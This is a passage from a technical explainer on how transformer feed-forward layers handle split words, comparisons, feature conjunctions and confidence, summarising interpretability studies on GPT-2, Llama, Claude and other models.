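The effect of attention is mostly specific to word pieces. In pairs of ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying the same attention output closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words by the same measure. There were over 6,000 pairs of each kind.

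Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward layer combines that signal with the second piece. Three attention heads produce most of this signal. The vectors they write have an average similarity of only 0.05 to the embedding of the intact word, so attention doesn't supply the whole word itself.

The evidence that the feed-forward layer combines the pieces is less complete. The 1% for attention is expected from the experiment's design, since attention's output is almost identical in "folder" and "food", so copying it changes almost nothing. The 53% for the feed-forward layer could partly reflect its response to the second piece alone. Few words end in "lder", so an output that depended only on this piece would already move the model considerably towards "folder". Copying the output from "holder", which has the same second piece, into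 "food" would show how much of the effect depends on "fo".

Setting the layer 1 feed-forward output to zero lowered canonicity for successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, a larger drop than for any other feed-forward layer, although layer 0 came close. Even 0.78 is above the average of 0.65 for the worst fifth of splits, so no single layer accounts for the whole effect. Removing any feed-forward layer after layer 3 had little effect. This fits poorly with the retrieval account, in which feed-forward layers begin to retrieve words around layers 3 and 4. However, the two studies used different measures, and the stream may contain enough information to identify the word several layers before it resembles the word's input embedding.

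### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families, ranging from 410 million to about 7 billion parameters. In every model, attention passed on information about the first piece, and feed-forward layers at about the same depth or just after affected whether the word came out right. The number of layers this took varied widely, and the best predictor was the model's positional encoding, its method of keeping track of token order.

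Learned absolute encoding gives each position its own vector, so a head that attends to the previous token has to compute which position that is. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, and ALiBi does so more crudely, by penalising distance. The table shows the first layer by which copying the entire residual stream at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap.

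| Positional encoding | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (six models) | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (BLOOM-7B1) | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute (five models) | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size, training data, tokenizer and activation function didn't separate the groups. The likely explanation is that a head with access to relative distance can pick out the previous piece in one step, but no one has tested this. If this is right, the variation in depth comes from how quickly attention can bring the pieces together, and is weak evidence about whether the feed-forward layers then retrieve or compose.

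Longer words take more layers partly because the middle pieces pass information along. In five-piece words, replacing the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 21%. The middle pieces were the same in both runs, so their vectors must have carried information about the first piece.

### What a smooth response can show

The argument against retrieval rests on one further experiment, in which Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 feed-forward output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. They found no threshold or sudden step, and concluded that this "rules out a discrete key-value retrieval account" of how the layer handles each input.

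It doesn't, because the scaling takes place after the step where a lookup would be discrete. By the time the layer has an output, the keys have already matched the input and σ has decided which neurons fire. Scaling the output gives

x′ + α Σ_i a_i v_i,

where x′ is the stream before the layer writes to it. The activations a_i stay the same for every α, so this sum changes smoothly even if the layer is a table.

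Suppose that exactly one neuron fires for "fo" plus "lder", with activation 1, and that adding its value v to the stream vector x′ gives exactly the vector for "folder". Suppose also that v is at right angles to x′ and 0.8 times as long. The similarity between x′ + αv and the vector for "folder" is then as follows.

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

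A single stored entry produced this curve, yet it looks much like the one in the experiment. It starts at 0.78, rises smoothly to its peak at α = 1 and then declines. The peak is unsurprising, since the stored value already has the right length and any other length gives a worse match.

The result is only weak evidence against a sharp lookup in later layers. If layer 3 used the output of layer 1 as a key and fetched the word only when the match was good enough, canonicity might jump at some value of α. But each word could have its threshold at a different α, and then an average over many words would still look smooth. The experiment provides no evidence about layer 1, where the composition is supposed to happen.

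### Experiments that would separate the accounts

A better test would change the layer's input. One could start with the input that layer 1 receives for "fo" plus "lder" and move it gradually towards the one for "po" plus "or". Let t be the share of the second input. If the layer has a neuron for each pair, like the table of digit pairs, the two neurons have activations

ReLU(1 − 2t) for "folder" and ReLU(2t − 1) for "poor".

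Halfway, at t = 0.5, both are zero and the layer returns neither word. A layer that multiplied a reading of the first piece by a reading of the second would instead return a mixture that includes the crossed pairs "fo" plus "or" and "po" plus "lder".

A sudden switch between the words would be good evidence for sharply matched entries. A gradual change would be harder to interpret, because some memories also respond gradually. In the Hebbian memory that Garcia and colleagues built, weights follow squared similarity. If the two words' vectors are at right angles, their weights would be about (1 − t)² and t², and both would stay above zero throughout the blend. So blending the inputs could rule out a table with one neuron per pair, but not every kind of store.

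Testing a model on new pairs of pieces would be more informative. As in the modular addition experiments, one could train a small model from scratch, show it each word both whole and in several splits, and then test it on splits it has not seen. A table of exact splits would fail this test, so a model that recognised the words would have learned something general about how pieces spell words.

One could also compare the neurons that matter for different splits of the same word. If "fo" plus "lder" and "fol" plus "der" depend on the same neurons in a layer, and few other words do, those neurons probably hold an entry for "folder" that either split can activate. If which neurons matter depends mainly on the pieces, and the same neurons serve many other words containing those pieces, composition is more likely.

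### Splits that training never showed

Artificial splits already provide part of the test with new pairs. An ordinary tokenizer always splits a given word the same way, so the model's training data should almost never contain "shown" as "sh" plus "own". A word can also be split in many ways. Each of the n − 1 gaps between its n letters can be cut or left alone, so "folder" has up to 31 splits and "northeastern" up to 2,047.

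Models handle many of these surprisingly well. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow instructions) on 20 benchmarks, with the text split at random and then letter by letter. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single letters. OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Context must have helped, since a model can often answer a question without recognising every word in it. But Llama-3.1-8B could also repeat single words from unusual splits over 90% of the time, even before instruction tuning.

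*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models given text as single letters represent many of the whole words in their hidden states, although its measure may overestimate how many. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) finds that this ability differs greatly between languages, models and tasks.

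A table of exact token sequences can't explain these results, because the sequences were not available to be stored. By the definition used here, the model is computing when it gets from an unfamiliar split to the right word, but the information about that word must still be stored somewhere. When the input is "fo" plus "lder", the model never uses the input embedding of "folder", yet it produces a vector close to the one that embedding would have led to. That vector reflects what folders are as well as how the word is spelled. The later weights must therefore contain information specific to "folder", and the composition account doesn't specify where in those weights it is.

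The most plausible explanation, which combines the two accounts, is that the model stores representations of words and reaches them by an approximate match on the pieces. Such a match would work for many splits the model has never seen. It would also explain why the model often understands words with typos, and why Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance (48% before instruction tuning and 56% after) when Zheng and colleagues asked it to distinguish correctly spelled words in unusual splits from real misspellings. A general spelling rule should handle "show" plus "n", but an approximate match can easily fail there because a lone "n" begins so many other words.

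How far this applies to ordinary text is uncertain, because the feed-forward experiments in both studies used words that have their own token. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude words that the tokenizer splits, since these have no intact version to compare against. But detokenization matters most for rare words, technical terms and names, whose pieces usually appear in the same order. Llama-2-7B receives "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" together whenever "northeastern" appears in running text, so it has many chances during training to store that exact sequence. Feed-forward layers may well rely more on stored entries for these words than the artificial splits suggest.

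## Combining features: comparisons, conjunctions and boundaries

A neuron that fires whenever one number is larger than another has to do more than match a text pattern such as "fo" followed by "lder", because "7 and 3" and "52 and 40" share only the relation between the numbers. If feed-forward neurons test relations like this, the original description of keys as text patterns is too narrow. The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that seem to multiply readings of two addends already suggest that it is. The evidence from comparisons is less direct, and neurons that detect conjunctions ("A and B are both present") are hard to classify as computation or lookup.

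### Years after 1732

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their score was the total probability of the later years minus the total probability of the years up to and including the start year. It averaged 81.7% across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and dates.

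They then replaced one component's output along one route with its output for a start year ending in 01, and measured how much the score dropped. Feed-forward layers 8 to 11, the last four in the model, mattered most. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where the logit lens shows them promoting "32" itself. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 then promote the years after 32, and layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of those years.

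| Feed-forward layer | Drop when only its direct effect on the output changes | Drop when only its effect through later layers changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

These four layers and seven attention heads account for most of the behaviour. When only they received the real start year and everything else received 01, the score was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original. In the opposite arrangement, the score fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured years that were too early.

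Hanna and colleagues also examined the 3,072 neurons in layer 10. Most had almost no effect. No single neuron separated valid years from invalid ones, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of scores up or down, while the set of valid years changes with the start year. But the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more neurons made it sharper.

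Suppose, for example, that one neuron exists for each of the thresholds 10, 20, 30 and so on. Each fires if the start year is at least its threshold, and promotes all years above that threshold. For a start year of 32, three neurons fire. The year 45 gets three contributions, 25 gets two and 15 gets one. The year 31 also gets three, which is wrong because it comes before 32, and fixing this takes more thresholds. The real neurons have less regular patterns, but their contributions add up in the same way.

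In this task the attention heads deliver only the start year, and the candidate end years exist only as outputs, so the keys don't test a relation between two numbers. The layers have to turn each of 97 possible start years into a pattern of scores, and a table with 97 entries could do that perfectly. Every two-digit number must have appeared many times in GPT-2's training data, so good performance can't show whether the model uses a table or a rule. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit could work internally as a lookup table.

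The start years lie in order around a curve in the input to these layers, which a rule could use. But removing the directions that contain the curve hardly changed performance. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the attention output lowered the score only to 64.7%.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a price range from $1732 to an incomplete price starting with $17. On a list of rising years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more feed-forward layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%.

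The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it predicts years after 1732, although the war must have started before it ended. The circuit could handle "1732 is smaller than 17", but the model doesn't use it there and repeats 32 instead. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and generalisation. The circuit's transfer between phrasings rules out a separate store for each one, but the model could still be using a single table for all of them. The same is true of the neurons that several arithmetic tasks share.

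### When the next word does not fit

Breaking lines in fixed-width text is a better test, because the model has to combine two varying quantities. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In their main example, lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit on the current line.

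The model receives tokens, not characters, so it first has to count the characters. Attention heads do most of the counting in the first two layers by adding up token lengths. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream, and it represents line width on a similar curve.

Attention also compares the count with the line width. Some heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. They then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One of these heads gives almost the same output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them. So the model's first comparison of two quantities doesn't rely on a feed-forward layer.

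The second comparison, between the remaining space and the next word, happens much later. Gurnee and colleagues found features, called break predictors, that promote a new line and become active only if the likely next word is too long for the line. Other features suppress the new line and become active only if the word just fits. When the likely next word was "aluminum", the two strongest inputs to the main break predictor were a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature that is active near the end of the line.

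At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. A single weighted sum can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real text, this sum ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't.

A weighted sum is exactly what a key computes. If r is the remaining space and l is the length of the next word, a neuron could compute

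ReLU(l − r),

which is 10 − 8 = 2 for "aluminum" and zero for "tin". This has the same form as the neuron ReLU(x − y) that helps to find the larger of two digits. Its key would test a relation, and it would work for any combination of length and space.

But nobody has shown that Claude contains such a neuron. The features come from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once, so they don't identify individual neurons or even a single feed-forward layer. Feed-forward layers plausibly combine the two quantities, since both are already at the same position and combining them requires a nonlinear step. The break predictors also come in families, whose members cover different combinations of length and space. This could mean that the model has many table-like entries, but it could also be a result of the method, because the same dictionary divides the smooth curve for the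 character count into ten separate features.

The interventions support the earlier steps better than the final one. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the count greatly affected the model's error only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count in this subspace changed whether the model predicted a break after "also called", and so did changing the remaining space in its own two-dimensional subspace. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes, diverted the counting heads' attention and disrupted the prediction, while most other pairs of characters had only moderate effects. These results show that the decision depends on the count and the remaining space, but they don't isolate the components that compare the space with the word.

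### Repeating the result in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models, using text with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78% of the line breaks and Pythia-410M 64%, but even GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicted only 20%. GPT-2 XL is much larger than Pythia-410M, so size can't be the main reason for the difference. T-Tech suspects the training data.

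Most of the models represented the count on a smooth curve, but the details differed from Claude's. A linear probe after Claude's layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. In the open models, the best layer gave 87% for Gemma-2-9B, 79% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36% for GPT-2, and it was never one of the first two layers. Three dimensions were enough for most of the open models, compared with six for Claude. Some of these differences could be due to the texts used, because the Claude study mixed many line widths.

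Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four other ordered quantities in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found clean curves only for quantities the model can read from the current token, and messier representations for those it has to gather from several positions. This fits poorly with the result for Claude, which has to gather the count from every token in the line. The rotation of the curves also depended on the model, and for indentation it was much stronger in Qwen than in Gemma.

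Neither study tested the final comparison with the next word, so the evidence for a relational test in late layers still comes from one model.

### More conjunctions than neurons

Conjunctions are simpler than comparisons, and there is a mathematical theory of how many a layer can compute. One neuron of the form ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), like the one for "Michael" and "Jordan", detects one pair of features. With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so detecting every pair this way takes about m²/2 neurons, or about 50 million for 10,000 features.

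Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that far fewer are enough if only a few features are present at once. Their construction has three steps:

1. Give each neuron a random group of features, with a weight of 1 for each feature in the group and 0 for all others.
2. Subtract 1, so that the neuron fires only if at least two features in its group are present.
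3. To check whether A and B are both present, average the activations of all neurons whose groups contain both.

A neuron in the average may fire because of some other pair in its group, but most of the others then stay silent.

A small example with carefully chosen groups shows why this works. Eight features sit at the corners of a cube, and each of 14 neurons is assigned a group of four corners. Six neurons each get the corners of a different face, six each get the corners of a different rectangle that cuts diagonally through the cube, and two each get four corners that share no edges. Any two features then appear together in exactly three groups, and any three features in exactly one.

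Suppose at most two features are present. If they are A and B, all three neurons for that pair output 1, so their average is 1. If they are A and C, only one of the three fires, so the average for A and B is 1/3. No other absent pair gets more than 1/3, so a threshold of 1/2 gives the right answer for all 28 pairs with half as many neurons. The saving grows quickly with the number of features, and with 64 features the same design detects 2,016 pairs with 126 neurons. But the design depends on sparsity. If A, C and D are present, the average for A and B rises to 2/3, which is above the threshold, so the layer wrongly detects B.

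The number of neurons the random construction needs depends on the form of the input. The main result of Hänni and colleagues uses on the order of m^(2/3) neurons for m features, up to logarithmic factors, even if the input features are in superposition. For 10,000 features, m^(2/3) is about 460. This many are needed for deep networks, where extra layers have to clean up accumulated errors. For a single layer, one of their theorems gives about √m, and a power of log m is enough if every feature has its own input slot.

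The logarithmic factors are large, however. The proof for separate input slots uses about (log m)⁸ neurons. For 10,000 features, that is 52 million neurons, slightly more than one per pair. The proof guarantees a saving only for much larger numbers of features, though smaller layers may well work in practice.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights lets a linear readout recover every conjunction, so finding a conjunction with a probe doesn't show that training produced it.

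Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved limits in the other direction. Suppose that a network has to compute a particular list of M conjunctions. Specifying which pairs are on the list takes on the order of M log M bits, because each entry is a choice among many possible pairs. A network of width n has about n² weights per layer. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and there are only a few layers, then

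n ≥ c √(M log M)

for some constant c. Turned round, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n conjunctions. Adler and Shavit also give an error-free construction with about √M · log M neurons, which is close to the limit. Merely representing M features, without computing them, can take as few as log M neurons.

This is consistent with much smaller layers being able to detect every pair, because those layers don't have to store which pairs matter. Whatever reads their output selects the relevant ones.

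The number of bits grows at the same rate as the F log F weights that Garcia and colleagues needed to store F facts, because the network has to store an arbitrary list of conjunctions just as it would an arbitrary list of facts. This counts as computation in the theory, but the storage it needs grows as it would for a memory.

### What trained networks learn

Training doesn't necessarily produce these constructions. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to detect all 4,950 pairs of 100 features, with three present at a time. Every neuron read all 100 features rather than a small group. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, with no visible pattern in which features got which value.

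For any pair of features, this divides the neurons into four classes, according to which of the two weights each feature has. The readout adds the average activation of the neurons with equal weights for both features and subtracts that of the neurons with different weights. With a constant input of 0.05, the neurons with two positive weights output 0.25 when both features are present, and the rest output zero. When only one feature is present, the added and subtracted amounts are both 0.15 and cancel. Other features add noise, which mostly averages out over many neurons.

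Anyone who knows the reading weights can use the same method to write down the readout for any pair without training it, so the hidden layer isn't a list of pairs. The network didn't form such a list even when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair.

When a network has to learn a particular list of conjunctions, what it learns looks more like a lookup table. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found that small networks trained on logical formulas often give each conjunction a code, meaning a small set of neurons that all compute it. In their example, neurons 4 and 10 both detect the conjunction of inputs 3 and 6, and other conjunctions use different but partly overlapping sets. Past a certain number of conjunctions, the network has no room for more codes and its accuracy breaks down.

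The training objective can also affect whether a network shares neurons between features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with fewer neurons than features learned only half of its 100 features when training penalised squared errors, but learned all 100 about equally well when training penalised the fourth power of the errors. These are all toy networks, and language models have a different objective and much less tidy features.

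### Recognising famous names

Conjunctions can be hard to classify as computation or lookup. One example is a network that has to recognise eight athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. It receives a first name and a surname and should output 1 only if they belong to the same person. The neuron ReLU(Babe + Ruth − 1) is a logical AND, but it is also a memory entry for Babe Ruth, of the kind that Google DeepMind looked for in Pythia.

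Researchers first built a solution by hand, using six neurons instead of eight. Each neuron covers four athletes and fires when it receives one of their first names and one of their surnames. Each athlete activates three neurons, and the network accepts a name only if three neurons fire. "Peyton Manning" activates three, but the invented name "Peyton Ruth" activates only two, and "Babe Jordan", also invented, activates none. For 64 athletes, 12 neurons are enough.

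They then trained a network with six neurons on the same task. A couple of its neurons worked in roughly this way, but others formed pairs that did something the researchers hadn't expected. These pairs give every first name a score and the matching surname the opposite score, for example 1 for Babe and −1 for Ruth, and 2 for Peyton and −2 for Manning. If s is the total, the two neurons compute

ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s).

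For a real athlete, s is zero and neither neuron fires. For "Peyton Ruth", s is 2 − 1 = 1, so one of them fires and counts against the name. Two such neurons can recognise any number of athletes, as long as no first name or surname occurs twice. But later layers can't identify the athlete from these neurons' output, so a model would still need something like the handcrafted detectors to recall someone's sport.

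This pair of neurons tests whether two numbers cancel. It is as compact as the two neurons that find the larger of two digits, but it is a pure lookup because the scores are arbitrary. Nothing about the names Donovan and Mitchell implies that their scores should cancel, so the network can recognise Donovan Mitchell only if training has stored matching scores for them. A low number of neurons is therefore weak evidence of a rule. The weights for the digits follow a short formula, while the scores for the names need a list that grows with every athlete.

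### When a conjunction counts as computation

A detector for Babe Ruth helps with no other athlete, so it is lookup by the definitions used here. A similar neuron would be part of a computation if its inputs were general features and its output stayed correct for combinations that never appeared in training. For example, a neuron that detects when a sentence is a question and its subject is plural could help choose a verb in millions of new sentences. Later neurons can also combine its output with other features, just as a calculator's circuits combine many simple conjunctions.

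Adler and Shavit provide a way to compare how many weights lookup and computation need. If three of 1,000 features are present at a time, there are about 166 million possible inputs. A network that stored the right output for each input would need far more weights than one with 1,000 conjunction detectors, because each detector depends on only two features. Applying the conjunctions to a new input is computation, even though the list of conjunctions may be arbitrary and in that sense memorised.

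One could test for a comparison by changing both quantities by the same amount. If a neuron in Claude computes the length of the next word minus the remaining space, its activation should stay the same when both grow by three characters. If neurons instead detect conjunctions such as "ten characters needed and eight left", different neurons would respond after the change.

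## Neurons that change confidence or remove information

If a neuron works as a memory entry, its value should supply content that fits the pattern its key matches, such as a fact or a group of likely next words. Many values do promote recognisable words, but some neurons write vectors that have almost no direct effect on any token's score, and others partly subtract what they have just read.

### Less confidence, same order

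The formulas so far leave out normalisation. Before each layer and before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

Suppose that the final stream is c + n, where n lies in directions that the unembedding W_U maps to almost nothing. Leaving aside constants, the token scores are then

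W_U (c + n) / size(c + n) ≈ W_U c / size(c + n).

A larger n hardly changes the numerator but increases the denominator, so every score shrinks by the same factor.

For example, suppose a model gives three possible next words the scores 4, 2 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector that is perpendicular to the residual stream and √3 times as long, in a direction that W_U maps to zero. The stream becomes √(1 + 3) = 2 times as long, so normalisation halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0.

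| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| coffee | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| milk | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The neuron makes the probabilities more even without favouring any word, so their order stays the same. Their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the next word is "tea", but falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if it is "milk".

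*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron like this among the 98,304 in a GPT-2 Medium model. It is in the last layer and has the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron. The model was trained with weight decay, so a neuron with weights this large probably does something useful. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation shrank the scores more and entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called it an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy.

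Setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text. In some cases, raising this neuron's activation lowered entropy.

### Separating the two routes

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism at the neurons' natural activations. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with the scale of the final normalisation allowed to change and once with it held fixed. Holding the scale fixed leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the scores.

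In GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects differed substantially for six entropy neurons but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The model's unembedding turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions have almost no influence on any score. All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B and several other models, although the effects varied.

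Entropy neurons are in the last layer, where the logit lens is most reliable, so their values really do seem to lack token content.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced each normalisation step in GPT-2 models with division by a constant, fine-tuning the models as they went. The entropy neurons became inactive, which further supports the idea that they work by changing the scale.

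The models performed surprisingly well without them. On web text, GPT-2 Medium's loss was only 0.025 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned for just as long with normalisation intact. Longer fine-tuning didn't close this gap, so normalisation seems to provide a small lasting benefit, though not necessarily through entropy neurons. The altered GPT-2 XL also became extremely overconfident on a few passages from another collection of text. Its average loss on that collection was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, while the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Missing entropy neurons could explain this overconfidence, but it disappeared when the researchers left out passages with tokens absent from the fine-tuning text, so unfamiliar input may be the cause instead.

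### Hedging on repeated text

Entropy neurons have a much larger effect on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model became very confident during the second copy because it could predict each token by looking back at the first. One entropy neuron became more active at the same time. When the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first copy, entropy during the second copy fell by up to 70%.

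Attention heads that detect repetition help activate this neuron. Disabling one of these heads substantially lowered the neuron's activation, and disabling two more brought it close to its level during the first copy. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this link and examines whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the prompt when the prompt conflicts with what the model has stored.

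The neuron's response to repetition is part of a computation by the definitions used here, because it reacts to the repetition of any text, including passages that never appeared in training. One could still call it a memory entry whose key is "this is a repetition" and whose value is "be less confident", but that entry stores no continuation of the text.

### Common words and suppressed words

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust each token's score according to how common the token is. When a model has little information about the next token, it can rely on overall token frequencies, and Pythia 410M's predictions move closer to those frequencies as its confidence falls.

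To find the neurons involved, the researchers scored each token by the logarithm of its frequency minus the average logarithm across tokens. They then replaced individual neurons' activations with their averages, but restored the part of the output that followed these scores. For five selected token-frequency neurons, restoring this part considerably reduced the replacement's effect on loss. These neurons therefore act partly by shifting predictions across the whole vocabulary along a single scale from rare to common tokens.

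One of these neurons has a value that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. On average, the model favours common tokens even more than their frequency warrants, so activating the neuron brings the predictions closer to the true frequencies. The value's content is readable, but it is a general correction that doesn't depend on the topic of the text.

The suppression neurons of the final layers, which lower the scores of a few tokens, conflict more directly with the idea that a value promotes what its key predicts. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is more active when a year comes next. The researchers suggest that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that it corrects for other neurons that promote years too strongly. The key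 then fits the memory description well, but the value lowers the score of the expected answer.

### Writing against the key

A neuron can also counteract its own input. If a plain neuron reads k · x and adds a·v to the stream, the reading afterwards is

k · (x + a v) = k · x + a (k · v).

If k · v is negative, the neuron weakens the signal that activated it. For example, if the reading is 2, the activation is 2 and k · v = −0.5, the neuron lowers the reading to 1. The cosine similarity of k and v measures this opposition regardless of the vectors' lengths, and is −1 if the neuron writes in exactly the opposite direction to the one it reads.

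Gurnee and colleagues noticed that almost every neuron that fires on a very large share of inputs has a key and a value pointing in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the model's depth. The researchers couldn't explain this.

Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, found that most neurons oppose their input in models they trained with plain, ungated layers. They measured this by the inner product of a neuron's value with its average reading direction on real text, which accounts for σ and normalisation. In three models with 405 million parameters, the inner product was negative for 83.2% of neurons, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest inner products in absolute value, 98.5% opposed their input. The opposition was strongest around the middle layers, and neurons that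 reinforce their input appeared among the top 16 only in the last two layers.

The pattern appeared within the first few percent of training. It didn't appear when the researchers trained smaller models on the same tokens in random order, so word frequencies alone can't produce it.

Few of these neurons affect the output directly. About seven in ten wrote in the opposite direction to the one they read, passed a signal to later layers and barely changed the token scores. Only one in twelve moved the scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and most of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Interpreting a neuron's value vector as a list of words it promotes therefore works for only a small minority of neurons in these models.

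When Oh and colleagues reversed the values of the opposed neurons, predictions shifted towards common tokens. This shows that the neurons' direction matters. But reversal is harsher than removal, because it makes a neuron that weakened a signal strengthen it instead.

The figure of 83.2% also overstates how many neurons mainly erase, because it includes every value more than 90° from the reading direction, even by a small margin. If the cosine is −0.2, only 4% of the value's squared length points against the reading direction, and the other 96% could carry new content. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no cosines below about −0.8, and even at −0.8, 36% of the squared length lies in other directions.

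### Subtracting through a closed gate

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* compares each neuron's value with its two reading vectors in 12 gated models. In early and middle layers, the value tends to point the same way as the vector in W_up, so an active neuron strengthens what it reads. In the last few layers, the typical alignment is slightly negative.

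In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had a value clearly aligned with or against one of their reading vectors (with a cosine cut-off of 0.5). In layers 7 to 11, the share reached half. More than 80% of these aligned neurons strengthen the W_up reading when a separate condition in the gate is met. By contrast, a late neuron in OLMo-7B removes the direction for "again" where the next word is often "meanwhile" or "instead", perhaps to avoid confusing the alternatives. When its activation is weak, however, it can reinforce "again". The study did not remove any neurons to test these roles.

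*Weakening Neurons*, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, classifies neurons in gated models as strengthening or weakening. According to its subtitle, the weakening neurons have "outsize influence".

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) found in *Closed Gates Leak* that strengthening neurons also remove information. The σ of most gated models is slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate doesn't turn a neuron off completely. If a neuron's W_up reading is 3, SwiGLU gives an activation of about 5.3 when the gate reading is 2 and about −0.8 when the gate reading is −1. A strengthening neuron therefore adds a lot of what it reads when its gate is open and subtracts a little when the gate is closed.

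These small subtractions add up. In the middle layers of the ten gated models tested, 53% to 91% of neurons were strengthening, but 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. Averaged over all directions, a feed-forward layer cancels 15% to 46% of what is in its input, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of those directions.

The partial cancellation between adjacent layers is poor evidence that later layers select which features to keep. Patrawala and colleagues (2025), who had noticed the cancellation, suggested that later layers filter out unsuitable features from earlier ones, which would be a kind of computation. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that a layer shrinks the previous layer's output from a different token at least as much as the output it actually receives.

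They also gradually removed the negative part of σ while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average cosine between the outputs of adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, so the cancellation disappeared. With ordinary continued training, the cosine was still −0.170. Removing the negative part raised the loss by 0.165, or 18% in perplexity. But small models trained without it from the start had only 32% of the usual shrinkage and performed no detectably worse, so a model can come to depend on subtraction through closed gates without needing it.

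### Few neurons, many neurons

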